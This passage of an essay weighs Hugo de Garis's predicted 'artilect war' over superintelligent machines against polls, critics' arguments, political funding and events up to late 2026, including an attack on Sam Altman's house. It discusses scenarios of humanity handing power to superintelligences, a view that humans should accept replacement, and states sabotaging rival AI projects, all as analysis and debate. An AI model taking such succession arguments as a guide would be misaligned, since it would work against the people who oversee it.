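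Even a reliable 50/50 result would not show that people are ready to fight. De Garis noticed that most of his listeners were, like him, both awed by artilects and horrified by the war. Ambivalent people could split evenly in a vote, and so could two groups of fanatics, but only the fanatics would be likely to turn violent. In 2016 British voters split 52 to 48 over leaving the European Union, and many felt strongly about it, but after years of argument the country left without a civil war.

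He didn't consistently rely on the even split, either. His gut feeling in the manuscript was that "when push really comes to shove" most people would side with the terrans, because fear is such a powerful emotion.

### What surveys find

Public surveys match his gut feeling better than they match the votes at his lectures. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent opposed building superhuman AI now. Some of them wanted to wait until it was proven safe and controllable, and others wanted it never to be built. YouGov polled British adults in January 2025 for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60 percent favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans.

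Campaigners paid for both polls and helped decide what to ask, which is a reason for some caution. The American figure also can't show how many people are terrans in de Garis's strict sense, because it combines people who would wait with people who would never build.

Researchers are much closer to an even split. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower than at present, 27 percent the present speed and 38 percent faster. More than a third of the researchers also saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction, so a fair number must see a serious danger and still not want to slow down.

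| Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De Garis's audiences, by 2008 | Building artilects despite the risk of extinction | 40 to 60 percent in favour |
| 2,000 American adults, 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64 percent said not until it is proven safe, or never |
| British adults, 2025 | Outlawing AI smarter than humans | 60 percent in favour |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The best speed of progress for humanity | 35 percent slower, 27 percent the same, 38 percent faster |

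These questions are too different for their results to be compared directly. The Pew Research Center made a better comparison by asking the same question of the public and of experts who had presented work at AI conferences. In results published in April 2025, 51 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. Only 11 percent of the public were more excited than concerned, compared with 47 percent of the experts. The question was about AI in general, not artilects, but the difference between the groups suggests why de Garis was surprised by his votes. He seems to have guessed roughly what the public would say and then asked people who were closer to his own field.

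The main division at present is therefore between a mostly wary public and a much smaller group of specialists who disagree with each other. None of these surveys measured how much people would give up for their opinion. Telling a pollster that superintelligence should wait requires no sacrifice, and many of those who say so use AI every day.

### What the critics got right

Some of de Garis's critics were more skeptical of the machines he predicted than of the war. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, the robotics researcher Chris Malcolm (2000) was surprised that so many well-educated people took such ideas seriously, and set out to explain why they were "silly". The transhumanist wiki on Fandom also quotes him calling de Garis's scenario "entertaining science fiction horror stories".

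Even if Malcolm were right that superhuman machines are a silly idea, people could still go to war over them, because the terrans need only believe that artilects are coming. Europeans executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft, although witchcraft wasn't real. The progress of the past few years has made it harder to dismiss the idea of superhuman machines, so Malcolm's view now matters more as a warning about expert confidence.

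Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, is a less clear case. Fandom lists him as a critic because he called the scenario a "hellish nightmare", like something out of the *Terminator* films, but that describes how bad the war would be, not how likely it is. His former colleague J. Mark Bishop recalls that Warwick himself observed in *March of the Machines* (1997) that robots already had the brain power of an insect, and predicted that machines would supersede people.

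De Garis and Warwick debated in Zurich in March 2000. De Garis asked Warwick which side he was on, according to *Hugo de Garis*, and Warwick said he was against building artilects. De Garis felt a shiver go up his spine. The exchange reminded him of the Bolsheviks and the Mensheviks, whose intellectual disagreement, as he saw it, ended in the Russian civil war. He called his account of the evening the first shot in the artilect war.

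The comparison is poor. The Bolsheviks and Mensheviks split in 1903, but the civil war began only after a world war had wrecked the Russian state, and the Bolsheviks' main enemies in it were the Whites, whom most Mensheviks refused to support. De Garis had also picked one of the few quarrels among intellectuals that came before a war, when thousands of others led to no violence. Warwick was a poor example of a terran, too. Surgeons had implanted a chip in his arm in 1998, and he hoped people would upgrade themselves, which puts him closer to the cyborgs.

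Ray Kurzweil, who took the optimistic side against de Garis in a BBC programme, has a stronger objection. He expects people to merge with their machines through many small steps, each taken for an ordinary reason such as treating a disease. There would be no single moment to rise up and no clear line between the two armies. De Garis replies that people would convert at different speeds and that the unconverted would grow more frightened. That is a reasonable account of why people would be afraid, but it doesn't answer Kurzweil's point that they might never find the right moment to act on their fear. De Garis's own idea of "creeping cosmism" supports Kurzweil here, since people who only want slightly smarter computers could end up with an artilect that nobody chose.

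In October 2026 Torres returned to the question of war from the other side, in response to *AI 2040*. The paper, by Kokotajlo and others, describes a good future where people willingly hand all power to trustworthy, "virtuous" superintelligences. Torres objects that those who want this haven't thought about how the change from human to machine rule would happen, and reckons that nearly all of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want it. Some enthusiasts think people will come round once they understand what a posthuman paradise offers, which Torres finds highly dubious. Torres presents what follows as a scenario, not a recommendation, and supports only debate and persuasion.

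Torres exaggerates by treating the other side as if it had no supporters. De Garis found some in every lecture hall, though building artilects and handing over the government to them are different proposals. But Torres is right to worry more about a lopsided split than an even one. In a working democracy, a large majority can usually get a law passed, so it has no reason to fight. A lopsided split becomes dangerous when a small group has enough money and power to go ahead anyway, and the majority concludes that voting is useless. De Garis expected something similar when he wrote that the cosmists would include some of the richest and most powerful people alive.

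The majority would also have trouble agreeing on what to fight for. Torres quotes an open letter in which Scott Alexander, who thinks superintelligence might well kill everyone, wants to give scientists the time they need to make it safe. He rejects a permanent ban because it would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Alexander and a strict terran could support the same pause but would oppose each other once it ended.

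### The record so far

De Garis was wrong about the timing of both the public debate and the machines. According to Singularity Weblog, in 2012 he expected the question of species dominance to be mainstream by 2014, helped by a Hollywood film on the subject and Steven Spielberg's *Robopocalypse*. Spielberg shelved *Robopocalypse*, and most people began discussing the subject only after ChatGPT came out. The machines came sooner than he expected. In 2001 he doubted that they would reach human levels of intelligence within fifty years.

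| De Garis's step | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Household robots get smarter every year | Chatbots and AI agents did |
| The public takes alarm | Majorities in American and British polls wanted delay or a ban |
| Cosmist and terran parties form | No major party formed around the question |
| People attack company heads and factories | Somebody attacked Sam Altman's house |
| Governments ban advanced machines | Politicians proposed bans |
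| The terrans strike first | Nothing of the kind |

The attack on Altman's house in April 2026 is the closest match to the violence de Garis forecast. He had imagined terran hate groups and vigilantes, and bodyguards for leading researchers. He expected the attacks to harden both sides, but most prominent people who fear superintelligence condemned this one, including Eliezer Yudkowsky. They had practical as well as moral reasons. Killing the head of one company would leave its chips, programs and competitors in place, and it would make lawmakers less willing to listen to anyone who shared the killer's fears.

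The reaction also counts against de Garis's theory of why people would attack. If fear of extinction were enough to make people attack, those who think extinction most likely should be the most violent. Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, did write in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international agreement. That would be a first strike of a sort, but states would carry it out under a treaty, against a building.

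Terrans can usefully be compared to American opponents of abortion, many of whom believe that the other side is responsible for millions of killings. Since the early 1990s, extremists in that movement have murdered at least eleven people and attacked many clinics, while nearly everyone else in it has worked through elections and the courts. So even when people believe the stakes are enormous, most of them can keep campaigning peacefully for decades while a few kill. The comparison is limited because opponents of abortion aren't afraid for their own lives and don't expect to lose the power to act. A terran who came to believe that the last chance to stop an artilect was a month away would think the courts were too slow.

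So far, support for banning superintelligence has come from both left and right, rather than dividing people into the parties de Garis expected. Bernie Sanders, on the left, proposed a ban, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. Both agree on this issue with people they oppose on almost everything else, which makes it harder for the dispute to become a war between two existing camps.

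Political funding is just as mixed. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the political fund Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Brad Carson, the former congressman who argued with Dan Faggella in New York, helped to set up a rival group that wants stronger rules, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave it $20 million. Companies trying to build very powerful AI are therefore funding both sides. Elon Musk was likewise running an AI company of his own when he sued OpenAI in 2024, in one of the field's best-known lawsuits, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission.

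De Garis expected the two camps to separate, with the cosmists eventually living on an asteroid, but for now they work in the same offices. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter about pacing development, and presumably they still work beside colleagues who didn't. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, describes a sharper clash at Musk's company xAI. An employee argued online that people should build a "worthy successor", and that if it took the atoms in our bodies to make data centres, we should "accept that fate". He was the kind of cosmist de Garis had in mind. Musk, who was also trying to build a superintelligence, fired him soon after learning of the post.

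None of this rules out a war late in the century. But if one comes sooner, it is more likely to be between governments that both want superintelligence than between cosmists and terrans. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would try to sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the rival was about to gain a decisive lead, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. They hoped this threat would keep states from racing ahead, much as nuclear weapons have deterred attacks.

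De Garis's reasoning about striking before it is too late applies better to the United States and China than to his terrans. Both countries already have armies, no court can settle a dispute between them, and each has reason to fear what the other would do with a lead. Wrecking a half-built data centre might also gain either country months or years while killing far fewer people than a purge would. But the other country could retaliate, and both have nuclear weapons.
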